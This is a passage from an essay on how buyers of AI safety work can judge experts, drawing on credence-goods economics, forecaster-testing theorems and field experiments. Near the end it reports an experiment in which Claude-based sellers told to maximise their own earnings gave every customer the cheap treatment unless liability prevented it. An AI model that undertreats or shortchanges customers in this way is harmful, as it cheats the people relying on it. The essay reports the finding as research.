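For a buyer of safety work, the model's main limit is that it mostly concerns competent sellers who may cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention in a footnote that sellers may differ in ability and may conceal it. They leave this out because it is less specific to credence goods, not because they think it less important. But the chief executive also has to worry about a finalist who is honest but mistaken. Equal margins would not help with that, because they only remove the motive to lie.

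*The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) adds differences in ability between sellers. Some always diagnose correctly, others are right with a probability between one half and one, and customers cannot tell them apart. Since a less able seller can copy an able one's price list at no cost, both earn the same profit.

The market can then settle into several patterns. In some, able sellers follow their diagnoses and customers benefit from their skill. In others, every seller gives every customer the same treatment, and the able ones ignore their diagnoses. Adding able sellers to a market of the second kind changes nothing. A philanthropist who pays to train safety reviewers should therefore ask whether they will be free to use their judgement or will work for firms that sell everyone the same package.

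A buyer who doubts a reviewer's judgement may do better to overrule it. Suppose 80% of models need a deep review, and a firm is right 70% of the time about which ones do. On average, a review's value exceeds its cost by about 3.1 if the lab follows the firm's advice, and by 4 if the lab orders a deep review of every model. Liu and colleagues note that overconfident sellers may keep following their own diagnoses, so the buyer might have to suggest reviewing every model deeply.

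This calculation still overestimates imitators' ability. In Liu and colleagues' model, less able sellers misjudge which treatment a customer needs but carry it out as well as anyone, whereas an imitator may well do the deep review badly too.

Sellers can also choose how much to spend on improving their accuracy. Liu and colleagues show that a seller who cares only about profit spends nothing if customers cannot observe this. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) connects the same weak incentive to medicine, citing a finding that doctors did not use common diagnostic tests in 44.8% of the cases that called for them. Liu and colleagues suggest making ability or investment visible, for instance through certification.

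Concern for reputation can also discourage good practice. Liu and colleagues describe a model by Dai and Singh in which less able experts rely on an extra test, so able experts avoid it even when it would help, for fear of looking less able. A strong security candidate might refuse a routine outside check for the same reason, which makes a refusal hard to interpret.

A skilled seller may still put in little effort. *Effects of qualification in expert markets with price competition and endogenous verifiability*, by Schneider and Bizer, models a market in which skilled experts sometimes reach the right diagnosis with little effort and unskilled experts never do. Skilled experts can therefore more easily get away with doing less. *Expert qualification in markets for expert services* (2017), a laboratory version by the same economists, found that skilled participants did put less effort into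 diagnosis. A buyer who has found a genuine expert still needs some evidence that the expert did the work.

Honest error also makes dishonesty harder to detect. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) gives an example in which one problem in three is serious and experts mistake 20% of mild problems for serious ones. Even if every expert is honest, only 71% of the problems they call serious are serious. A lab that learns its deep review was unnecessary therefore learns very little about whether the firm lied.

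### Second opinions

A buyer who suspects that a reviewer has not looked hard can pay another. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2003 model by Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky. In it, finding the right service takes effort that the customer cannot see, and there are so many possible services that two sellers who guess will never agree. The customer therefore keeps asking until two recommendations match.

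However, if all sellers worked hard, no customer would bother with a second opinion, and then no seller would work hard. At best, the market settles at a point where some sellers shirk and some customers check; at worst, no seller works hard and customers stay away. Unlike a single customer, a funder with many grants can avoid this problem by announcing in advance that she will have a fixed share of them, chosen at random, re-examined, and by continuing to do so even when the results are good.

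A funder should ask reviewers a question with many possible answers. Two lazy reviewers will often agree on whether a model is safe, because there are only two answers. If she asks each to name the most serious weakness in a training method, without telling either what the other said, a match is better evidence that both examined the method. The match is weaker evidence if the reviewers belong to the same circle.

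*Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2023) finds that when customers can seek a second opinion, an increase in fraudulent recommendations may cancel out the benefit of more accurate diagnosis.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

Darby and Karni suggested that one seller should diagnose the problem and another should treat it. A consultant who will not sell the lab any monitoring software has no reason to exaggerate the need for it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's analysis implies that separating the two jobs works best when they share little work, as with prescribing and selling drugs. Separation is wasteful when they overlap, as when a mechanic has to take an engine apart to find the fault. Much alignment work is probably more like engine repair, because a team has to study a model at length before it can say which tests the model needs.

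Separating diagnosis from treatment removes the diagnostician's motive to exaggerate, but it does not give him a reason to be careful. Bester and Dahm proposed a contract in 2018 that solves both problems, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain. If a cheap treatment the diagnostician recommended fails, the customer pays him less and pays the difference to the firm that provides the treatment. In the lab's case, a scoping firm that wrongly recommended a shallow review might lose 3, which would go to the firm that then had to do the deep review. The lab's total bill would stay the same, so it would have no reason to invent a failure or hide one.

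The contract fails if the two firms collude, or if nobody notices that the cheap treatment was inadequate. It also assumes that the customer can still get the expensive treatment afterwards, which is reasonable for a car and for many security holes, but not for an irreversible failure.

The philanthropist can use a simpler version. Each of her two teams has told her what the field needs and that the team itself should provide it. Before inviting proposals, she could pay a researcher who will be ineligible for the grant to say which question most needs an answer.

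### Lemons

Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare the market in which sellers always fake the expensive treatment to the one in George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. In their model, every seller could do good work but chooses not to, whereas Akerlof's sellers have cars of fixed quality, and buyers cannot tell the good ones from the "lemons". Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average quality, and the price falls again.

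Suppose a good security product costs 6 to make and is worth 10 to a buyer, while a bad one costs 2 to make and is worth 3. If half the products are good, buyers who can't tell them apart will pay up to 6.5, so the makers of good products can stay in business. If only a third are good, buyers will pay at most about 5.3, which is less than a good product costs to make. The makers of good products then leave, and buyers are left with products worth 3.

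The security writer Bruce Schneier applied Akerlof's argument to security products in 2007. One of his examples was the Secustick, a memory stick that was supposed to destroy its data after several wrong passwords. Reviewers found they could bypass the password check. The Secustick and a secure stick would have looked similar to a buyer and made similar claims, so the buyer would have had no reason to pay more for the better one.

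Akerlof assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Ian Grigg, who works on financial cryptography, argued in 2008 that this assumption often fails in security because neither the buyer nor the seller knows what works. Grigg's account describes the honest but mistaken finalist better than Akerlof's used-car dealer does. It also means a contract that rewards sellers for revealing what they know may yield no useful information.

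The same process can drive skilled people out of a job market. A genuine security expert usually has other good offers, while an imitator may have none. If a lab offers what the average candidate is worth, the expert is more likely than the imitator to go elsewhere. A higher salary may attract her, but it will attract more imitators too, so the lab also needs terms that only a genuine expert would accept.

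### Signals that cost imitators more

In 1973, Michael Spence worked out when such terms can exist. In his main example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1. A unit of education costs 0.5 in money and effort for an able worker and 1 for a less able worker. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. Less able workers don't, because the same raise would cost them 1.5. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though in this example it makes nobody better at the job.

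A signal distinguishes experts from imitators only if sending it takes an imitator more money or effort than it is worth to him, and takes an expert less. A high price doesn't distinguish them if both pay the same. For example, a stand at a security conference may be expensive, but an imitator can rent one on the same terms as an expert.

A guarantee can meet Spence's condition. Suppose a security firm promises to pay 10 if an outside team chosen by the lab breaks in within 90 days. An expert firm expects to pay out 10% of the time and a bluffer 60%, so the promise costs the expert 1 on average and the bluffer 6. If the contract is worth 3 to each, only the expert will sign.

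But a claimant who is honest and mistaken will sign too, because he thinks his own risk is 10%. Spence's condition sorts people by what they believe about themselves. The penalty deters bluffers, but only the break-in test can expose the self-deluded, and here it does so six times in ten. The penalty may also exclude an excellent small academic team that cannot afford to risk the money.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar result for fines. Even a small fine for inadequate treatment ends markets in which everyone sells the same treatment, because it allows an able seller to offer prices that are profitable only for someone who can tell when the cheap treatment is enough. A large fine can lead able and less able sellers to post different prices, so that customers can tell them apart, but less able sellers may then protect themselves by recommending the expensive treatment too often. A security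 chief who faces a heavy penalty for any breach would have the same reason to ask for every control on the market, and, as Herley pointed out, nobody could prove any of them unnecessary.

### Certifiers who profit by revealing little

A buyer who cannot design such a test might rely on a certifier who examines sellers and publishes the results. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier with no competitors may make the most money by publishing almost nothing.

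Suppose review firms are worth anything from 0 to 10 to a buyer, with every value equally common. A certifier tests them all but reveals only whether a firm has a certificate. Buyers assume the worst of any firm without one, so every firm wants one, and buyers value a certified firm at the average, 5. The certifier can then charge each firm almost 5 and collect nearly the whole value of the market, while buyers learn nothing about which firms are good.

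If the certifier published each firm's exact value instead, weak firms would have no reason to pay. Its best fee would be 2.5, and only the better half of firms would buy a certificate, so it would earn an average of 1.25 per firm in the market. If some firms did buyers more harm than good, the certifier would earn more by failing those firms, but not by ranking the rest. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

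This problem can arise even with an honest certifier and a careful exam, because the sellers pay and the certifier decides how much to disclose. A buyer who hires his own evaluator can ask for scores and reasons instead of a pass. The chief executive, whose three finalists already hold certificates, can ask each issuing body what share of candidates fail and ask each finalist for his score.

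## Mathematical results on telling real forecasters from false ones

A funder or lab leader who distrusts certificates could ask people who claim expertise to put probabilities on future events, then compare those forecasts with what happens. Goldman thought such track records might be a novice's best evidence. Mathematicians and economists have worked out how much a track record can prove about a forecaster, and they found that under some conditions it proves nothing.

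### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it rains on 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though he cannot tell a wet day from a dry one.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. His constant 30% forecast is off by 0.7 on wet days and 0.3 on dry ones, which gives a score of 0.21. If a second forecaster correctly sorts the days into one group with an 80% chance of rain and another with a 10% chance, and forecasts accordingly, she is calibrated too, but her score is about 0.11 because she can tell which days are more likely to be wet.

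MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, so it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, for both forecasters. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates days with different chances of rain, and it is 0 for the man and 0.10 for the woman. Neither has any calibration error, so a buyer who checked only calibration would rate them equally.

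A Brier score, where lower is better, means little on its own. In a desert where it rains on 10% of days, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09, which beats a skilled forecaster's 0.11 elsewhere. Funders and lab leaders can compare two forecasters fairly only if both answered the same questions.

Forecasters get the best Brier score, on average, by stating what they believe, but a prize for the winner can give them a reason to state something else. MacKay was leading a World Cup forecasting contest in his mathematics department with a few games left, so he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. A buyer who wants honest forecasts should make any bonus proportional to the score.

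*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a genuine expert can also mislead to some extent while staying calibrated. If an event happens on 30% of days overall, she could forecast 30% every day and hide what she knows about each day. She could not stay calibrated if she exaggerated, for example by saying 95% on days when she knows the chance is 80%.

### Passing a test without knowledge

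The man in the example had to know the town's average. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a simple test that he could pass without knowing even that. The test compares his average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. He says 50% on the first day. After that, he says 0% if his forecasts have been too high so far and 100% if they have been too low. His errors keep cancelling out, so the gap between the two averages shrinks towards zero whatever the weather does.

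A full calibration test is harder to pass because it checks the 10% days, the 80% days and every other group separately. Any fixed forecasting recipe can fail it. If the weather turned out dry whenever the recipe gave a 50% or higher chance of rain, and wet whenever it gave less, the forecasts would be badly wrong in every group. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass by choosing his forecasts partly at random. For every possible infinite sequence of wet and dry days, he will be calibrated in the long run with probability 1.

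Calibration might just be a weak test, but later theorems cover much harder ones. Olszewski and Sandroni define a *theory* as a rule that gives the probability of rain after every possible history of past weather. They consider tests with two properties:

- Whatever process generates the weather, an expert who announces that process fails with probability at most ε.
- The verdict on any date depends only on the weather and the forecasts up to that date. They call this *future-independence*.

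It can be proved that if any such test passes true experts with probability at least 1 − ε, someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass it with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, for any δ above zero and whatever the weather turns out to be. For example, if a test guarantees true experts a 95% chance of passing, an imitator who knows the test can guarantee almost the same chance. A pass may then have a diagnostic value of about 1.

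Alvaro Sandroni published a related theorem in 2003 for tests that reach a verdict in finite time and that true experts are unlikely to fail. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) covers tests that can use an infinite record. It shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that a true expert always passes, provided the test is "Borel", a technical condition that any test a buyer could run would meet.

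The proof of Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster wins if he passes the test. Suppose the opponent must first reveal his method, which may be random. The forecaster can then announce that method as his theory and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test passes true experts with at least that probability. By the minimax theorem, neither player in such a game gains from knowing the other's randomised plan in advance, so the forecaster has a plan that does almost as well without knowing the opponent's. Future-independence ensures that the minimax theorem applies.

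*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives a simple example of the trick. Suppose claimants face ten yes-or-no questions, which have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A benchmark gives each set a probability of 1 in 1,024, and a claimant passes if he gave the correct set a higher probability than that. An imitator picks one set at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1 in 1,023. He fails only if he ruled out the correct set, so his chance of failing is 1 in 1,024.

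The tester could stop him by requiring a win by a wide margin. But if all ten questions were even bets, an expert who correctly said so would fail too. The theorems require that true experts pass on every possible process, including those that even an expert can barely predict.

Olszewski and Sandroni defend this requirement by arguing that people value knowing the odds, even when the odds are fifty-fifty. Economists, for instance, have put much effort into testing whether share prices move at random. But a funder choosing between people who claim expertise can usually drop the requirement. If a competent person should be able to answer her questions, she loses little by rejecting an expert who can say only that nobody knows.

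### Ways out, and which a funder can use

Choosing such questions is one way to restrict the theories that claimants may announce. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem does not extend to processes whose probabilities always stay outside some middle range, such as 40% to 60%. Pomatto works out exactly which restrictions make a reliable test possible. Such a test exists if and only if an outsider can spread his belief over the admissible theories so that their weighted average is very different from every one of them. The best test then checks whether the claimant gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the outsider would by forecasting from that average.

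For example, suppose everyone agrees that a machine has the same chance of breaking down each day, and that this chance is a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. A claimant must name the percentage in advance. After enough days the true figure will be obvious, and an imitator has only a 1 in 99 chance of having named it. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that the buyer could have learned the figure from the same data without an expert. If the claimant named it correctly, she gains a reason to trust him about the next machine.

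Keeping the test secret also helps. The theorems assume that the imitator knows the test, or at least the odds of the tester choosing each test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an imitator cannot prepare for all future-independent tests at once. A chief executive can therefore keep the scoring details secret until the forecasts are in.

Another way to get around the theorem is to require the claimant's whole theory on the first day, including forecasts for histories that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this kind that no imitator can be sure of passing. They do not claim that an imitator would probably fail, and they stop short of recommending the test. Requiring forecasts only a fixed number of steps ahead is not enough to get around the theorem. A funder cannot use this method because no claimant could give probabilities for every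 possible course of AI development.

But the philanthropist can compare several forecasters. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes *cross-calibration*, a method due to Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks each forecaster on the days when all of them gave particular forecasts. On the days when the man said 30% and the woman said 80%, it rained 80% of the time, so he fails and she passes. A true expert always passes in the long run, while an imitator passes only under a set of processes that is small in a technical sense. The guarantee about imitators holds only if at least one of the forecasters is a true expert, so if both of the philanthropist's teams are imitators, comparing them may not reveal it.

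Comparison is harder when the buyer sees only the result of the option she chose. If she rejects a grant that an adviser favoured, nobody learns how the project would have gone. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) examines whether a long record can still show if a decision-maker or an adviser is better informed. A suitable scoring rule can do this if they commit to their choices at the same time, but in general no scoring rule can if one of them responds to the other. When the decisions are whether to accept risky projects, scoring also works if the adviser commits first, but not if the decision-maker does. A foundation that wants to compare its grant officer with an outside critic should therefore collect the critic's recommendations before the officer decides.

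A decision-maker who cares only about winning the comparison may make poor decisions. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed person can also secure more than half of the best achievable value, and choosing at random would already secure half.

A buyer who has some idea of how predictable the questions are can escape the impossibility theorems more simply. In an example from *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020), a claimant passes if he says that rain is more likely than not and it rains, or less likely than not and it stays dry. An imitator who tosses a coin passes half the time. A true expert also passes half the time if the chance of rain is always 50%, and the theorems rest on that worst case. But if the buyer thinks that all chances of rain from 0 to 100% are equally common, she should expect an expert to pass about 75 times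 in 100 days and an imitator about 50, a gap that luck would rarely close. Any funder can compare pass rates in this way, which is the ordinary use of diagnostic value.

Silva's main result is that an imitator can keep a good reputation forever if well-informed clients tell him what they know. Some historians think the oracle at Delphi gave good advice because it learned from the rulers and travellers who came from many lands to consult it. An evaluator whom every AI lab consults might likewise forecast well by repeating what the labs had told him. His forecasts would be useful, but they would not show that he could judge a problem that was also new to the labs.

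The theorems also treat an expert's knowledge as fixed, whereas real experts can investigate. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, use this to design a contract. A claimant receives 250 for naming which of two outcomes will not happen, and pays a fine of 600 if it does. An imitator who tosses a coin expects to lose 50, so he declines. An expert who is unsure can pay 50 for evidence that is right 75% of the time. His expected fine is then 150, leaving an expected profit of 50. If he is already at least two-thirds sure, he can skip the evidence and still expect to make 50 or more.

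This deters imitators who know they are guessing and fear the worst outcome but, like a guarantee, it does not deter those who are honestly mistaken. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that no contract can attract every expert and repel every imitator when the imitators hold confident beliefs unknown to the buyer.

A chief executive might prefer to hire someone on probation and keep testing him. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models this for a bad employee who can pay to fake the evidence. The employer has to limit how intensively she tests in order to deter faking. If she cannot commit to a plan, she either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake. If she can commit, she keeps the test the same throughout probation, even when she is nearly certain whether the employee is good. The chief executive could make that commitment by writing the tests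 and their dates into the contract.

### Lucky records

A short record can mislead even without trickery. If 10,000 people guess the outcomes of ten even bets, about ten of them will get every one right. Suppose ten experts also bet, and each is right 90% of the time. Three or four of them will have perfect records, so a person with a perfect record has only about a 26% chance of being an expert. After twenty bets, the expected number of perfect records is about 0.01 among the guessers and 1.2 among the experts, so a perfect record almost certainly belongs to an expert. A donor who hears that an analyst correctly predicted ten developments in AI should ask how many other people made predictions.

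Scoring forecasters on their probabilities uses more information than counting their right and wrong answers, but telling good forecasters from bad ones still takes many questions. MacKay compares someone who knows the true probabilities, all close to 50%, with someone whose forecasts are always 10 percentage points off. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

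Large contests make the problem worse. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score. Weaker contestants' forecasts were more scattered, and a few of them happened to err in the direction of what actually occurred.

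The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently, but real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes. He notes that some leading forecasters in real tournaments have stayed accurate from year to year, which luck alone would not explain. A buyer with a fixed budget would still probably learn more by asking a few claimants 400 questions than by asking many claimants 100.

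### When everyone can see the track records

In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community in which every past prediction is public and correctly scored, and found that using those records could obscure who the real experts were. The members try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each round, every member tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, some more accurately than others. She also moves her beliefs towards those of members with the best records so far. Huang measured how closely a member's standing, meaning how much others sought her opinion, matched the accuracy of her beliefs.

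When members ranked one another but formed their beliefs alone, their rankings soon came to match their accuracy. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the match was much weaker when members also listened to those ranked highest, and the average member's beliefs were less accurate. Some members had good early records by luck, and others copied their errors. Once everyone held similar beliefs, the records could no longer separate good judges from bad ones.

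Having members ignore the rankings for the first 50 rounds helped most. Accuracy improved greatly, and standing matched accuracy as well as it did without copying, until opinions converged again. Having half of the members choose at random whom to listen to helped less.

Huang contrasts this with a more optimistic model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to consult and reliable people come to lead. The damage therefore depends on how fast people start copying those who succeed early. The danger seems real in a field as small as AI safety. A funder who scores claimants' forecasts could ask for them privately and wait to publish a ranking until the record is long.

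### Why experts rarely say "I don't know"

Some questions are unanswerable, and a buyer needs to be told when she has asked one. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models experts who want to look competent. In the model, a good expert knows the answer to any answerable question and recognises an unanswerable one, while a bad expert can do neither.

Suppose half of all experts are good, 40% of questions are answerable, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. If every expert without an answer said "I don't know", 3 in 8 of those who said it would be good experts facing an unanswerable question. That answer would therefore lower an expert's reputation (the buyer's estimate of the chance that he is good) from 50% to 37.5%.

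If the buyer later checks only whether answers were right, every expert without an answer will guess rather than say "I don't know". A correct guess makes the buyer certain that the expert is good. A wrong guess shows only that he had no answer, which leaves the buyer's estimate of the chance that he is good at the same 37.5%. It doesn't lower that estimate further, because good experts without an answer have as much reason to guess as bad ones.

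The incentives change if the buyer also finds out whether the question was answerable. A good expert who faces an unanswerable question then has an excuse for not knowing, and the buyer would catch him if he guessed. The table shows a bad expert's reputation when everyone else is honest.

| What a bad expert does | Reputation if the question was answerable | Reputation if it was unanswerable | Average |
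| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says "I don't know" | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Guesses | 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0% | 20% |

Even the bad expert does better by admitting ignorance. But if 80% of questions were answerable, he would earn 10% on average by admitting ignorance and 40% by guessing, so he would guess. With these figures, full honesty requires at least half of the questions to be unanswerable. A buyer who tests claimants only on answerable questions therefore encourages them to bluff.

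Backus and Little also find that if experts care even slightly about the buyer's decision, checking whether questions were answerable can be enough, even if the buyer never learns the answers. If half of the experts are good, this works fully when no more than a third of questions are answerable. This is encouraging for safety work, where the answers may never be known.

Somebody still has to judge which questions were answerable. Backus and Little suggest that other experts should manage the experts, but then the buyer must again find an evaluator. She could instead create an unanswerable question herself. For example, she could give the detector team two copies of the same model under different names and ask which one its makers had trained to lie. A good team should notice that the copies are identical, while a team that confidently picks one is guessing.

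## Experiments on customers and lay judges facing experts

Economic theory predicts that either liability or verifiability will keep a seller of credence goods honest. Experiments show how real sellers behave and whether real customers can protect themselves. Most test honesty or persuasiveness separately from skill, so each addresses only part of the buyer's problem.

### A market in the laboratory

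Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, paid 936 students to act as sellers and customers in a market with the same costs, needs and values as the safety-review example. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and an expensive one cost 6. Anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6.

Four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds together. In each round, the sellers posted their two prices, the customers decided whether to buy, and the sellers then diagnosed, treated and billed as in the theoretical model.

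The economists switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off, creating 16 versions of the market. In versions with reputation, customers could recognise a seller who had treated them before, but they never learned how that seller had treated others. In versions with competition, customers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose among them; otherwise, the computer paired each customer with a seller at random.

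The table shows six of the versions. Undertreatment is given as a share of the customers who needed the expensive treatment.

| Market | Trade | Undertreatment | Share of possible gains realised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither safeguard | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Neither safeguard, with reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Neither safeguard, with competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
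| Verifiability, with reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |

In the basic market, theory predicted no trade without a safeguard and the full gains from trade with either liability or verifiability. Results with liability came close to the prediction, but verifiability alone made almost no difference. Without liability, customers in this market earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by refusing every offer.

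Verifiability failed mainly because it requires equal margins on both treatments, and sellers set them only about 4% of the time. Sellers most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earned them 4 and 2 respectively and so rewarded undertreatment. These prices look fair because an honest seller who charged them would split the gains equally with her customers. A lab that negotiates a "fair" price for a deep safety review could make the same mistake.

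Even the few sellers who posted equal margins gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the customers who needed only the cheap one. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of such experiments, attributes this to how sellers feel about their customers' earnings. In a follow-up with 128 people, fewer than a quarter acted purely for their own profit. Some were generous, which helps explain why the market with no safeguards did better than predicted. Others were spiteful or disliked unequal earnings, and equal margins let them act on those feelings at no cost to themselves.

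With neither safeguard, more than a quarter of the sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and about as many always gave the cheaper treatment and charged the higher price. Customers had difficulty telling the honest sellers from the others. Reputation cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but it did not reduce undertreatment unless customers could also see which treatment they had received.

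Competition lowered prices, which brought in customers, but many of them got worse treatment. Kerschbamer and Sutter call the rise in undertreatment from 53% to 73% significant, although the original paper found no clear effect of competition on undertreatment across all its markets. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. This is a reason for a lab not to award safety reviews to the lowest bidder.

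The results do not seem to depend on using students. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a repeat of the experiment with 96 car mechanics as sellers, who responded to liability and verifiability much as students did. The mechanics were more inclined to overtreat at first, perhaps out of professional habit.

Every seller in the experiment diagnosed every problem perfectly, so the results are much more useful for writing a contract than for choosing whom to sign it with. Customers also learned at once when a treatment had failed, which buyers of safety work often do not. After being undertreated, customers bought in the next round only 32% of the time, compared with 57% after an adequate treatment. A lab that never finds out that a review was inadequate cannot react like this, so reputation would probably protect it even less.

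### Taxi rides in Athens

Outside the laboratory, bad service can come from dishonesty or incompetence, and researchers often cannot tell which. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) studied taxi rides because a long detour is probably not an honest mistake. Three undercover passengers went to the same taxi stand in Athens a minute or two apart and asked for the same destination. One only asked for the destination, in Greek. Another added, in Greek, that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. Taxis charge the same tariff all over Greece, so drivers could expect any Greek to know it. Each passenger carried a GPS logger, and the economists used the recorded route to calculate the correct fare.

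Kerschbamer and Sutter report the results of the full study, which covered 348 rides. Drivers took longer detours with the two passengers who said they were strangers than with the apparent local. They overcharged 23% of the English speakers but only 6% of the Greek speakers. The drivers thus tended to cheat each passenger on whatever he seemed not to know. The design cannot rule out that some were simply more willing to cheat a foreigner. In the published version, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) found that how rich a passenger looked made no difference.

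Most drivers were honest even when cheating was easy. They charged 77% of the foreigners the correct fare, although they could have kept any extra money and would probably never see these passengers again.

In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some passengers mention that their employer would pay for the ride, and drivers overcharged those passengers more often. A consultant may reason the same way about a foundation spending somebody else's money.

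Balafoutas advises customers not to seem clueless. A patient might mention a fictitious doctor in the family, and a car owner might memorise a few technical terms. A similar tactic had little effect on Swiss dentists.

### Dental check-ups in Zurich

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent the same man, with the same X-ray, to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had slight decay in the enamel of one tooth, which did not need a filling according to the Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Some recommended as many as six, and between them they proposed to fill 13 different teeth. Their average estimate was 535 francs, then about $550.

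In half of the visits, the patient said he had also sent his X-ray to an online service for a diagnosis. Of the 90 dentists who heard this, 24 recommended a filling, compared with 26 of the other 90. Perhaps the dentists expected they could explain away any disagreement. A chief executive who tells a security consultant he will "get a second opinion" may likewise gain little if he cannot judge between the two.

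Some things a patient could observe did predict the advice. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, and the others after 9.8. Dentists with unfilled appointments have more to gain from unnecessary work. A buyer could ask a safety consultancy how soon it could start, though a short wait might also mean that other customers think poorly of it.

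Swiss law requires dentists to display their price level, but only 39% did so. Those who complied were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling, after allowing for other differences. Perhaps people who follow one rule tend to follow others. Displaying prices would stop being a useful signal if patients began to rely on it, because any dentist can put up a price list.

Dentists with informative websites were no more likely to give the right advice. Of the 130 dentists who gave the right advice, 82 had such a website (63%), as did 37 of the 50 who recommended fillings (74%). The website therefore had a diagnostic value of about 0.85, so it counted slightly against a dentist, although a difference this size could be due to chance.

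Gottschalk and colleagues concede that some of the dentists may have been mistaken. Between them, the dentists proposed filling 13 different teeth, which suggests that they read the same X-ray very differently. But error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the patient did not mention the online service, 38% of dentists recommended a filling if he was cheaply dressed and 20% if he was expensively dressed. The 28% figure is useful to a patient who wants good advice, whatever the cause.

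Each dentist saw the patient only once, so the study shows how common bad advice is but not which dentists usually give it. To choose between two dentists, a patient would need to test each on several cases, as researchers do when they measure doctors' competence using actors posing as patients.

### AI systems as sellers and customers

An AI system can now act as the seller, with written instructions from its owner about what to aim for. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested whether customers benefit from seeing those instructions. He used the 2011 market with competition, but ran it for only one round. Some sellers were people and others were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

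When people sold to people, about 70% of the sellers planned to treat every customer honestly. The AI sellers, instructed to maximise their own earnings, gave every customer the cheap treatment unless liability prevented it. With neither safeguard, 66% of customers were willing to buy from human sellers, compared with 44% to 50% from AI sellers. With liability, about 78% bought from either kind of seller.

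Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. The most popular choices were to maximise the seller's own earnings and to maximise the combined earnings of seller and customer. Some customers could see which objective each seller had chosen, while others could not. With neither safeguard, disclosure had these effects:

| | Objective hidden | Objective shown |
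| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers who bought from anyone | 66% | 80% |
| Customers who chose an AI maximising its seller's earnings | 53% | 11% |
| Customers who chose an AI maximising combined earnings | 20% | 58% |
| Market income, as a share of the maximum | 52% | 74% |

When every AI had to maximise its seller's earnings, disclosure instead reduced the share of customers who bought from 70% to 56%, and customers reacted sensibly in both cases.

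Disclosure worked in this market because the AI followed the objective that customers saw. A mission statement does not bind a human claimant like this, and a bluffer can copy one word for word. If a consultancy sells reviews by an AI system, a lab could ask for the system's instructions and run the system itself. That would give the lab evidence about motive but hardly any about skill, since the AI sellers in the experiment were also given a perfect diagnosis of every customer.

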